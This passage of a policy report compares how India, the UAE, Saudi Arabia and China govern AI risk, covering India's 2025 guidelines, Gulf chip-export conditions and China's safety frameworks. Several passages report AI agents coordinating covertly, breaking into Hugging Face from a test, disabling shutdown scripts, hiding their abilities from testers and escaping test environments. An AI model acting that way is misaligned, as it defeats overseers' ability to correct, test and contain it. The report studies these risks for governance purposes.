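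On 7 March, between the order and the retreat, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. It has seven parts: computing power, an innovation centre to develop Indian models, public datasets, applications, skills, finance for start-ups, and "Safe and Trusted AI", which has by far the smallest budget. The mission originally aimed to provide at least 10,000 AI chips. By August 2025 the government was making more than 38,000 available to start-ups and researchers at subsidised rates, and it has since set a target of 100,000. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, calls the approach a "deployment-first philosophy".

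The safety part of the Mission has mostly followed the same priorities. By late July 2026 it was supporting thirteen projects on bias, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). Of these topics, only risk assessment could obviously include catastrophic risk. The Mission had also identified twenty proposals for Indian models, twelve of them large language models, so "applications first" has never excluded model development.

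### Seven principles

A government subcommittee published a draft of the guidelines in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 comments. In July the ministry appointed a new committee to revise the draft, under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The final version, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), was published on 5 November 2025. The committee adapted the guidelines' seven principles, which it calls sutras, from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance.

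| Principle | What the committee asks for |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | Trust in the technology, its builders, its supervisors and its users |
| People First | Human oversight, and final human control "as far as possible" |
| Innovation over Restraint | Rules that encourage adoption, and innovators who act responsibly and reduce potential harm |
| Fairness and Equity | Testing for bias, especially against marginalised communities |
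| Accountability | Responsibility that depends on an organisation's function, the risk of harm and the care it took |
| Understandable by Design | Explanations that users and regulators can follow, as far as is technically feasible |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Safeguards, detection of anomalies, early warnings, and a preference for small, efficient models |

The committee attached conditions to "Innovation over restraint", a phrase that sounds like Vance's speech in Paris. Innovators should act responsibly and try to reduce potential harm. The principle then states, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Taken literally, this applies only when the options are otherwise equal. If two ways of introducing AI into hospitals are equally safe and useful, a regulator should choose the one that starts sooner. If one of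 them carries even a small chance of shutting down every hospital in a state, other things are not equal and the principle does not apply.

A busy official may remember only the heading. The government's own summary lists among its key takeaways that the guidelines prioritise innovation over restraint, but the conditions appear only on a later page.

The committee puts "Trust is the foundation" first, explaining that "Without trust, innovation and adoption will stagnate." S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, wrote in the foreword that the success of every part of the Mission rests on safety and trust. This argument is also part of the British position, but Britain used it to justify an institute that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, while most of the detail from the Indian committee concerns fairness, explanations and complaints.

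### What the guidelines offer against catastrophe

Ravindran and colleagues sort AI risks into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and national security.

The committee says that loss of control "could disrupt public order and safety". In a passage on future risks, it adds that advanced systems might create covert protocols or work together in ways that spread disinformation, worsen security problems and cause "disruptive loss of control". The committee deserves credit for describing this problem ten months before Narayan told the British Parliament that agents had coordinated in much this way.

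Its remedies are mostly controls on systems already in use. People should be able to review or override AI at critical decision points. Where AI acts too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, the committee suggests automated checks, limits built into the system, or circuit breakers, which stop activity when it passes a set limit. An electricity company could similarly cut off an AI agent as soon as it tried a command outside an approved list. In critical sectors, the committee also wants regular testing, audit trails and reporting. These precautions are sensible, but they would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents involved.

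The committee uses "systemic risks" to mean disruption to the supply of AI caused by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. This differs from the EU's meaning and is close to the French worry about dependence.

Under national security, the committee lists disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons. None of the guidelines' six categories mentions biological or chemical weapons, although Britain and the United States both treat AI-assisted biological attack, one of the most serious catastrophic risks, as a priority.

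Most of the response is voluntary. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws covered many of the risks. It preferred to regulate uses of AI through the authorities for each sector, rather than regulate the underlying technology. Companies would adopt codes and standards, certify themselves and publish reports on their risks, with no legal penalty if they did not. Those that did might get public recognition, technical help, easier access to venture capital or a place in a regulatory sandbox, where a firm can test a product with some legal protection. Companies would also be encouraged to report AI incidents to a planned national database without fear of punishment.

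The committee also advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless these are necessary, and to give priority to risks that involve "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". The word "threat" could cover a catastrophe that has not happened yet. But the committee wants India's framework for assessing risk to be based on empirical evidence of harm, which will give little weight to dangers with no record of casualties.

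In one important exception, the committee recommends that India "require" human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, especially in critical infrastructure. This recommendation becomes binding only if a regulator or Parliament acts on it. The committee also expected that some voluntary measures might later become compulsory, and its long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks. A law in 2027 would be consistent with this approach, though perhaps earlier than the committee had in mind.

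### The movement towards a law in 2026

In December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. The first signs of a change came in mid-2026. On 9 July, according to Nadkarni, Krishnan said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation. The break-in at Hugging Face began the same day, so it cannot have prompted the announcement.

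By September public alarm about frontier AI had grown, and journalists asked whether India would slow down. On the 21st, unnamed IT ministry sources told the Press Trust of India that it would not. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) quotes them as saying, "We are not at the frontier end of it". They said the problem lay with frontier models, which India had never necessarily intended to build. They were concerned about safety but saw no need to pause any research. Remarks from unnamed sources carry less weight than a formal statement, but these fit the government's conduct, since India did not sign the Finnish declaration on human control of AI that day.

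The remarks are sound on one narrow point, that a pause in Indian research would do little to make OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model safer. But a frontier model built abroad can still harm India, just as a virus from abroad can.

On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that it was time for India to have a regulatory framework for AI and that a consultation paper would follow within a month, with safety as its most important point. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports the harms he named: deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users and psychological disorders. He called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". The paper would also cover skills and ensuring that no section of society was left behind.

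Cybersecurity is the only item on the reported list with an obvious catastrophic form, and the list omits loss of control and biological weapons. Deepfakes are a reasonable priority for a minister whose voters see them every day, and India already has binding rules on them. Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours to remove AI-generated content flagged by a court or a competent authority. Vaishnaw also said that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" and that law alone could not regulate AI. He wanted a "techno-legal" solution, in which engineers build legal requirements into the technology. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) describes the promised paper as the foundation of that framework. This approach works best for rules that are easy to express in code, such as requiring a label on every synthetic video, but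 nobody yet knows how to reliably build into a model the requirement that it stay under human control.

The minister went further on 23 October, saying that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that now required legislation and that the government would issue a consultation paper in the "coming weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that he also wanted human oversight across AI systems and urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He did not explain which risk had crossed the threshold or when.

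The month he had originally promised ended on 8 November. The next day, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. This is closer to the French stance than to "AI for All". The policy would protect a weapons programme from a supplier that spies on it or cuts it off, but the programme might have to defend its networks with weaker tools than its attackers use.

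The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper adds that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption.

The delay has some merit. A paper drafted in October mainly about deepfakes could have looked badly out of date by December, and a few more weeks might produce better questions. But the purpose of a consultation paper is to ask questions, and the ministry could have published one that asked about the new models. The models will also keep improving, so if new developments justify waiting in December, they will probably justify it equally well in March.

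### Are voluntary measures enough?

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected to the voluntary approach in its response to the January 2025 draft guidelines. IFF (2025) called self-regulation and broad ethical principles "helpful starts" that could not guarantee Indians' rights and welfare, and asked for enforceable legal standards. Its concerns were discrimination, privacy and civil liberties, but its objection is stronger for catastrophic risk. A bank that uses a biased model to refuse loans can compensate its customers after a court case, but compensation is of little use after an engineered epidemic.

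The voluntary system's incentives also have the most influence over the firms least likely to cause a catastrophe. A government certificate or a place in a sandbox could help a start-up in Bengaluru win its first hospital customer, but OpenAI and Anthropic need neither.

Defenders can reply that binding rules would have the same difficulty, because the leading developers are abroad. But India, like Britain, could pass a law covering domestic sales, and few companies would want to give up the country's more than 900 million internet users.

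Indian commentators have begun to treat frontier AI as a domestic risk. In Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), the columnist Lalitagauri Kulkarni notes that the Reserve Bank has identified AI as a new form of operational risk, the risk of loss when a bank's systems or procedures fail. Kulkarni worries about what frontier models could do to payments, telecoms and healthcare. In June the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic restored access to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions. An Indian bank could therefore face attackers with comparable tools while being unable to use the best ones to defend itself. Kulkarni asks whether governments should license access to such systems, and wants India to build institutions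 that can judge when a model is safe enough for Indian conditions.

India's method of spreading AI increases this exposure. Ravindran and colleagues recommend connecting AI to the country's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and documents that most Indians already use. This is probably the cheapest way to bring AI services to a poor village, but it also means a single failure could affect a very large number of people. The Unified Payments Interface, the main system for instant payments, handled about 20 billion transactions in August 2025 alone. If an attack stopped it for a week, street vendors and day labourers who keep little cash would suffer first. A government that prioritises the poor therefore has reason to care about the failure of critical systems, whether or not India ever trains a frontier model.

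The harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks is no longer speculative either. According to Nadkarni, IBM's 2026 survey classified 26% of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated. Even a regulator who acts only on "real and present harm" now has grounds to act on this part of the risk.

### The duty to report incidents

The government's best answer to its critics is that India already has a binding duty to report incidents. Since 2022, organisations have had to report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team, within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. Britain's pending bill and the EU's code both allow more time for reporting. The ministry sources who spoke on 21 September said that the duty covers cases in which AI agents act beyond their intended tasks, and that officials were already tightening the deadline and the rules on what reports must contain.

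India's reporting requirement helps most with cybersecurity incidents that happen in India. If a foreign company's agent broke into an Indian bank, the bank would have to report it within hours, and CERT-In could warn other banks. That is valuable, and few countries have a faster system. If the same agent escaped from a test environment in California and attacked only American servers, Indian officials might learn about it from the news. If a developer in Hyderabad found in testing that its model could help a novice grow a pathogen, there would be no cybersecurity incident to report.

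A reporting duty also applies only after something has gone wrong. It can limit a second attack and, over time, give India the evidence the guidelines call for, but it does not require anyone to test a model before connecting it to the payments system. The committee's recommendation to require safeguards in critical infrastructure would do more to prevent the first attack, and sector regulators could start work on it without waiting for the consultation paper.

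## Safety as an assurance to partners: the United Arab Emirates

Like India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) does not build the most capable models, but it wants to house the computers that run them. The AI charter and foreign-policy position that its government adopted in 2024 do not mention CBRN weapons or loss of control. Emirati policy addresses safety mainly through promises to the United States about who may use American chips and how operators will guard them. These promises make it harder for a hostile state to get the hardware or steal a model, but they do little about a model that its own developer cannot control.

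### The case for being a trusted host

The UAE has about eleven million residents, and its AI strategy puts full-time researchers at 0.19% of the population, less than half the American share. The country would therefore struggle to compete with California at inventing models. But it can supply capital, electricity, land and quick permits, which are most of what a data centre needs, and it could sell computing abroad as its oil income declines. In October 2026, the chief executive of G42, the country's leading AI company, presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE is also a natural customer for the Trump administration, which aims to export American technology to partners under its AI Action Plan.

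A country that hosts data centres can leave much of the model testing to the AI companies that use them. OpenAI has more people who can evaluate a frontier model than an Emirati regulator could hire in years. But only the host country can promise that nobody will steal the processors, copy the models stored on them or give a prohibited customer access.

The supplier can also enforce that promise, with a larger penalty than most regulators can threaten. If an Emirati company rented its machines to a Chinese military laboratory, the US government could stop the next shipment of chips, leaving a data center that had cost billions of dollars half empty.

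The drawback is that an assurance covers only what worries the partner. American officials worry most about China, so they ask for protection against China. Emirati officials would have to ask for any other protection themselves.

### What the national documents say about risk

The UAE government announced its vision for AI in October 2017, according to the OECD, and wrote most of the detailed plan the following year. The *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* has eight objectives, from building a reputation as an AI destination to training workers. It forecasts up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra output, assuming every industry automates as far as it can.

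Under the last objective, which covers governance, the government asked its AI and Blockchain Council to review "global risks from AI", without listing them. The same chapter warns that cyberwarfare capability will grow and that reliance on software makes an economy more vulnerable to disruption. It also supports an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. France shared this idea, and the UN has since taken it up in its own form. Like the French and Indian strategies of 2018, the plan came too early to deal with frontier models.

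The 2024 documents are harder to excuse, because the UAE had signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Eight months later the government published *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a list of twelve principles with two sentences on safety. One requires AI systems to meet "the highest safety standards", and the other encourages "modifying or removing systems that pose risks". The charter does not specify the standards or who would remove a system. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as non-binding.

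The UAE Government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) followed in September. Its passage on safety relies on the country's Cybersecurity Council and membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which supports a G7 code of conduct for AI developers. The government also supports international rules to hold nations accountable for AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations". Such rules might cover a cyberweapon, but the word "intended" excludes accidents and loss of control.

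At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, said that AI was moving at "breakneck speed" and that governments were "unable to keep up", according to TRENDS MENA. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024) records that Sharaf's office helped to write the 2024 position, but the policy does not express the same alarm.

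Neither 2024 document sets up a body to test frontier models or places a duty on their developers. The UAE was also not among the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes in November 2024. The most relevant measure on the government's portal in 2026 is *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets requirements for anticipating attacks on AI systems, monitoring them and responding to incidents. The policy would help a bank whose fraud-detection model came under attack, but testing whether a new model could itself plan such an attack is a separate task. Bahrain, a much smaller Gulf state, signed the Paris Call in November 2026, but the UAE is not on the published lists of signatories.

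### How chip exports bring security conditions

From 2023 the United States required a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, which let American officials set terms for each sale. The two governments agreed on a broader framework in May 2025, during a visit by Trump. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That November the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

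According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's note, some Emirati companies built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, in which chips sold to an approved buyer end up with someone else. An operator can guard against diversion by regularly checking serial numbers to detect missing racks, and by finding out who owns each company that wants to rent computing time. Locked rooms, access logs and encryption make it harder to steal a model.

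In July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for the most important buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the new rule, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names some of the companies that benefit.

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips since 10 July 2026 |
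|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed, but state-owned companies and contractors do not share the exemption |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Listed American companies, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Needed, but officials intend to "favorably review" applications |
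| Other companies | Needed, unless they apply for approval and get it |

G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" or apply again to keep their exemption after April 2027. The rule does not define the phrase "become U.S. companies." The UAE's national champion may have to become American to keep easy access to chips, whereas French leaders want sovereign AI so that their companies depend less on Washington.

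American officials no longer review each order from an exempt buyer, but they can still remove a company from the list, and separate bans on certain uses and users still apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, justified the change in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing the "diversion and misuse" of American technology. It added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. The agency did not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities.

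### The campus after the Iranian attacks

The chips are mainly for the UAE–US AI Campus, which Trump and the Emirati president unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) gives the campus's planned capacity as 5 gigawatts and describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. At full size, it could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

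The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. As of late October, the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the whole campus, were still expected to start running in 2026.

The war with Iran has already changed the plan. After the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video presenting Stargate UAE as a possible target.

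Sources told Reuters that officials would probably keep the first phase where it is, with better protection, and spread the other 4 gigawatts across the country. The officials were considering air defences, underground halls, and mountain sites for military data. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

The government is therefore willing to redesign its largest AI project, and perhaps accept higher costs and delays, because it takes the threat of missiles seriously. There is no sign that it has changed the size, timing or tenants of the campus because of what an AI model might do.

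### What guarding the hardware leaves out

The security conditions reduce some catastrophic risks, because good security and customer checks make it harder to divert chips or steal models. A hostile state that obtained tens of thousands of diverted chips could train a powerful model in secret. A thief who copied an existing model could remove its safeguards and use it to plan cyberattacks or work on a pathogen.

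The export conditions are less useful when the developer is a trusted partner. If OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, every processor could still have been in its proper rack and in use by an approved American company. Controls meant to detect stolen data leaving the building might have caught the agents' traffic. But nobody designed the export conditions to contain agents, and they do not require a developer to show that its agents will stay inside a test environment.

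Ordinary customers pose a similar problem. A student who pays for a chatbot and asks how to grow a virus has not diverted or stolen anything. Whether the student gets help depends on the developer's safeguards, which the export rules do not cover.

Some critics doubt that the conditions work even against China. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports the worry that Emirati computing power could be rented to Beijing. Counting chips would not reveal this, because the customer would use them remotely, so the protection depends on how carefully the operator checks its customers. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the July decision "inaccurate" and argued that the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an obvious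 interest in the decision, but his company also has a good reason to keep Chinese customers out, because it could lose its chip supply.

Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the decision on other grounds, calling for the commerce secretary to testify about possible national security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company affiliated with Trump's family. This does not prove that the investment influenced the rule, but an assurance depends on the partner's willingness to enforce it, and a partner with money at stake may be slower to object.

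### G42's thresholds and the Seoul promises

The fullest Emirati treatment of catastrophic misuse is a company policy. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre backed by the Abu Dhabi government, were among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

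G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, with advice from METR, an American research group that evaluates frontier models, and SaferAI, a French group that studies risk management. Its "frontier capability thresholds" are points at which a model needs stronger safeguards. G42 lists two current concerns, help with developing biological weapons and the automation of cyberattacks. The company pairs four levels of safeguards on deployment with four levels of security against theft:

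| Level | Safeguards on use | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | Few restrictions; open release is possible |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Adversarial testing and release in stages | Encryption, and access that needs several people's approval |
| 4 | Maximum protocols for high-stakes models | Maximum security |

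If a model approaches a threshold, G42 will "implement additional safeguards, modify system behaviors, or limit deployment". For a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, this might mean blocking requests for such help, offering the model only to a few vetted laboratories, and encrypting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. An internal board under G42's chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, oversees the work, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025). G42 also promised annual external reviews and transparency reports.

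This is much more specific than anything in the charter, but it is weaker on loss of control. G42's launch announcement included autonomous decision-making among the risks that the thresholds assess, but G42's own summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". After the incidents of 2026, autonomy should be treated as a current concern.

The framework also leaves the final decision to G42, much as the White House Accord leaves it to the companies that signed. It applies to G42's own models, so it does not give the UAE a say over what OpenAI runs on the campus.

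### Open models that nobody can recall

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including G42 but not TII. TII makes Falcon, the country's best-known family of open-weight models. In September 2023 it released a version with 180 billion parameters, which was then among the largest open models available. The foreign-policy position presents Falcon as a contribution to the global AI community, under the heading of fair access, and does not discuss misuse.

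There is a good case for such models. A hospital in Kenya can run one on its own machines and adapt it without paying an American company or sending patient records abroad. Falcon has also remained much less capable than the leading models, so releasing it has probably added little to catastrophic risk so far.

The charter's main remedy is to modify or remove a risky system, but this cannot be applied to copies that people have already downloaded, so any decision about risk has to come before release. G42's framework reflects this by allowing open release only at the lowest security level. A government could extend this practice by requiring the same check of every state-backed laboratory.

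### Saudi Arabia's similar offer

Saudi Arabia also has energy, land and public money, and makes much the same offer to American companies. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025. That November the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy as many advanced processors as G42 could, again with security and reporting requirements. Humain's chief executive promised not to buy equipment from Huawei.

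In 2025 Saudi Arabia also proposed a law for "data embassies", which would let foreign governments store data in Saudi data centres while keeping it under their own laws. This is another assurance to partners, this time about jurisdiction.

The July 2026 exemption covers only the UAE, but Morgan Lewis expects it to become the template for other Gulf states. That gives Saudi officials a strong commercial reason to copy Emirati controls on theft and diversion. They have no comparable reason to add rules on loss of control, because the United States has not made such rules a condition of buying chips.

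### Whose security the strategy serves

Critics also ask what the UAE will do with its computing power. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the national security adviser and the president's brother. The country bans political parties and has imprisoned critics for what they wrote online. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed the government used ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, to spy. The Associated Press linked the app to G42. A contributor to the AI Now Institute collection criticised the government's idea of an "AI economy" as a self-fulfilling vision that puts AI at the centre of everything.

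Emirati officials reject accusations of spying. After the ToTok report, the telecoms regulator said that the law prohibited unlawful interception, and the app's makers denied spying on users. In 2021, when journalists reported that the UAE had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus against reporters and others, the foreign ministry called the allegations "categorically false". The charter also promises privacy, human oversight and respect for fundamental rights.

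Those promises would be more reassuring if an independent body could enforce them. The July rule made the Emirati government eligible for easier access to items that the United States restricts for "crime control", a category that covers police equipment and exists partly to protect human rights. When American officials explained the change, they discussed Iran, trade and diversion, but not how Emirati agencies treat people at home.

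Surveillance makes the country's safety promises harder to judge, although it is not by itself a catastrophic risk as usually defined. The foreign-policy position calls for "checkpoints within AI tools" so that governments can ensure compliance with ethical standards. A checkpoint could let a technical expert test a model for dangerous capabilities or let a security officer read what users ask it, depending largely on who runs the checkpoint. An Emirati tester who found a serious fault in a G42 model would have to report it in a country where the national security adviser controls the company.

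## Growth and safety in one programme: China, South Korea and Japan

Unlike the UAE, which takes most of its safety conditions from a foreign supplier, China, South Korea and Japan write their own and put them in the same programmes that promote the industry. South Korea has a legal duty aimed at the most powerful models, but when the law took effect in January 2026 the government said that no model met the criteria. Chinese officials discuss loss of control and CBRN weapons at length in guidance, while their binding rules mostly control the content AI systems produce. Japan's AI law has no penalties. None of the three governments appears to have delayed or blocked a model because of a catastrophic risk.

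### The case for one authority

A start-up in Busan that builds hospital software may need cheap computing, patient data and permission to sell. If separate offices handle these requests, one can fund a product that another then forbids. A single ministry can answer all the requests in one letter, giving the company processors for a year and listing the tests it must pass before launch, so its engineers know the rules before they start work.

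A ministry that promotes the industry also tends to know more about it. If it allocates scarce processors, it learns months ahead who plans to train a large model, while a separate regulator might not find out until the launch. The allocations also give the ministry influence beyond fines, because a company that hopes for more processors the following year has a good reason to hand over its test results.

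Self-interest may also lead ministers to guard against catastrophic risk. A minister who has staked a career on AI would suffer badly if an AI-assisted attack closed the country's banks.

Finally, parliaments can pass limits on AI as part of a popular bill. In December 2024, during an impeachment crisis, 260 of the 264 South Korean legislators present voted for the AI Basic Act. Britain planned a separate bill on frontier models but has never introduced it.

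### "AI Plus" and the Chinese safety frameworks

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its main AI adoption programme, "AI Plus", on 26 August 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, governance and global cooperation. It aims for AI agents and new smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The devices include phones, cars and robots, so strong sales of AI phones would count towards the target even if factories changed little.

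The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates the work. One of the last numbered points deals with safety, covering opaque models, hallucinations (confident false answers) and bias. Provincial officials have a numerical target for adoption but none for safety. The State Council also asks for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, but it does not mention CBRN weapons or loss of control.

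Three weeks later, a standards committee called TC260 and the national computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which treats risk in more detail. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the framework. The drafters feared that terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They were particularly worried about retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. One of their remedies was to keep sensitive material out of the training data, which should help with what a model has memorised but doesn't stop it from retrieving such material later.

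The regulator had already said in its first framework, in 2024, that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sheehan and Singer describe the countermeasures as keeping final decisions with people at critical stages and equipping systems with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Like the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call, such a switch would not stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and China's developers publish many of the best open-weight models. For open models, the drafters proposed only that developers assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to those built on it, a proposal Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

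A third version replaced this one on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risk and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It is one of the fullest official documents anywhere in naming the risk, the first criterion used here to judge a strategy.

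The same Chinese safety document calls innovation the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The French have a similar worry about dependence. In the Chinese document, it appears a few pages from the passage on machines that resist being switched off.

### What binds Chinese developers

The frameworks are guidance. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said version 3.0 was not mandatory but that regulators could use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. Guidance can also turn into law quickly in China. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, a year after the first framework.

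China's main binding rules date from 2023. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public, in a form that could influence public opinion, must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The AI's output must uphold "core socialist values". Under TC260's technical requirements, assessors put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks listed in the requirements concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. A model that gave a correct recipe for a nerve agent would presumably fail some of the questions, but the test isn't designed to measure how much a model could help a determined chemist make one.

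Chinese officials can still keep a chatbot off the market before anyone uses it, a power the British and American governments lack. Sheehan and Singer find that the binding rules have mainly aimed to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Enforcement in 2026 fits that description. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions against apps including the video editor Jianying for breaking the labelling rules.

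Newer measures come closer to addressing catastrophic risk but add little force. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added AI to the statute but created no new binding obligations for developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. In July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models, which *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) says is meant to address data leaks and hallucinations. The May 2026 joint guidelines on agents are more relevant. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk.

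China may also pass a general AI law. A Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August that the country was speeding up its research on legislation. For now, the regulator seems to prefer yearly frameworks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the regulator as in no hurry to issue more binding law after its generative AI rules, and as keeping its influence through TC260's updates.

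Chinese experts close to the government also rank other AI risks above catastrophe. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 lists misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and says that the conditions that could trigger an existential catastrophe remain poorly understood. It still recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. No binding Chinese rule appears to require that yet.

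### What Xi and Trump agreed, and what they wrote down

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". AI was also on the agenda at his three summits with Donald Trump that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

The two countries had one earlier agreement to build on. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. Little more had followed by the Beijing summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. That summit moved AI into what Fudan University (2026) calls a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

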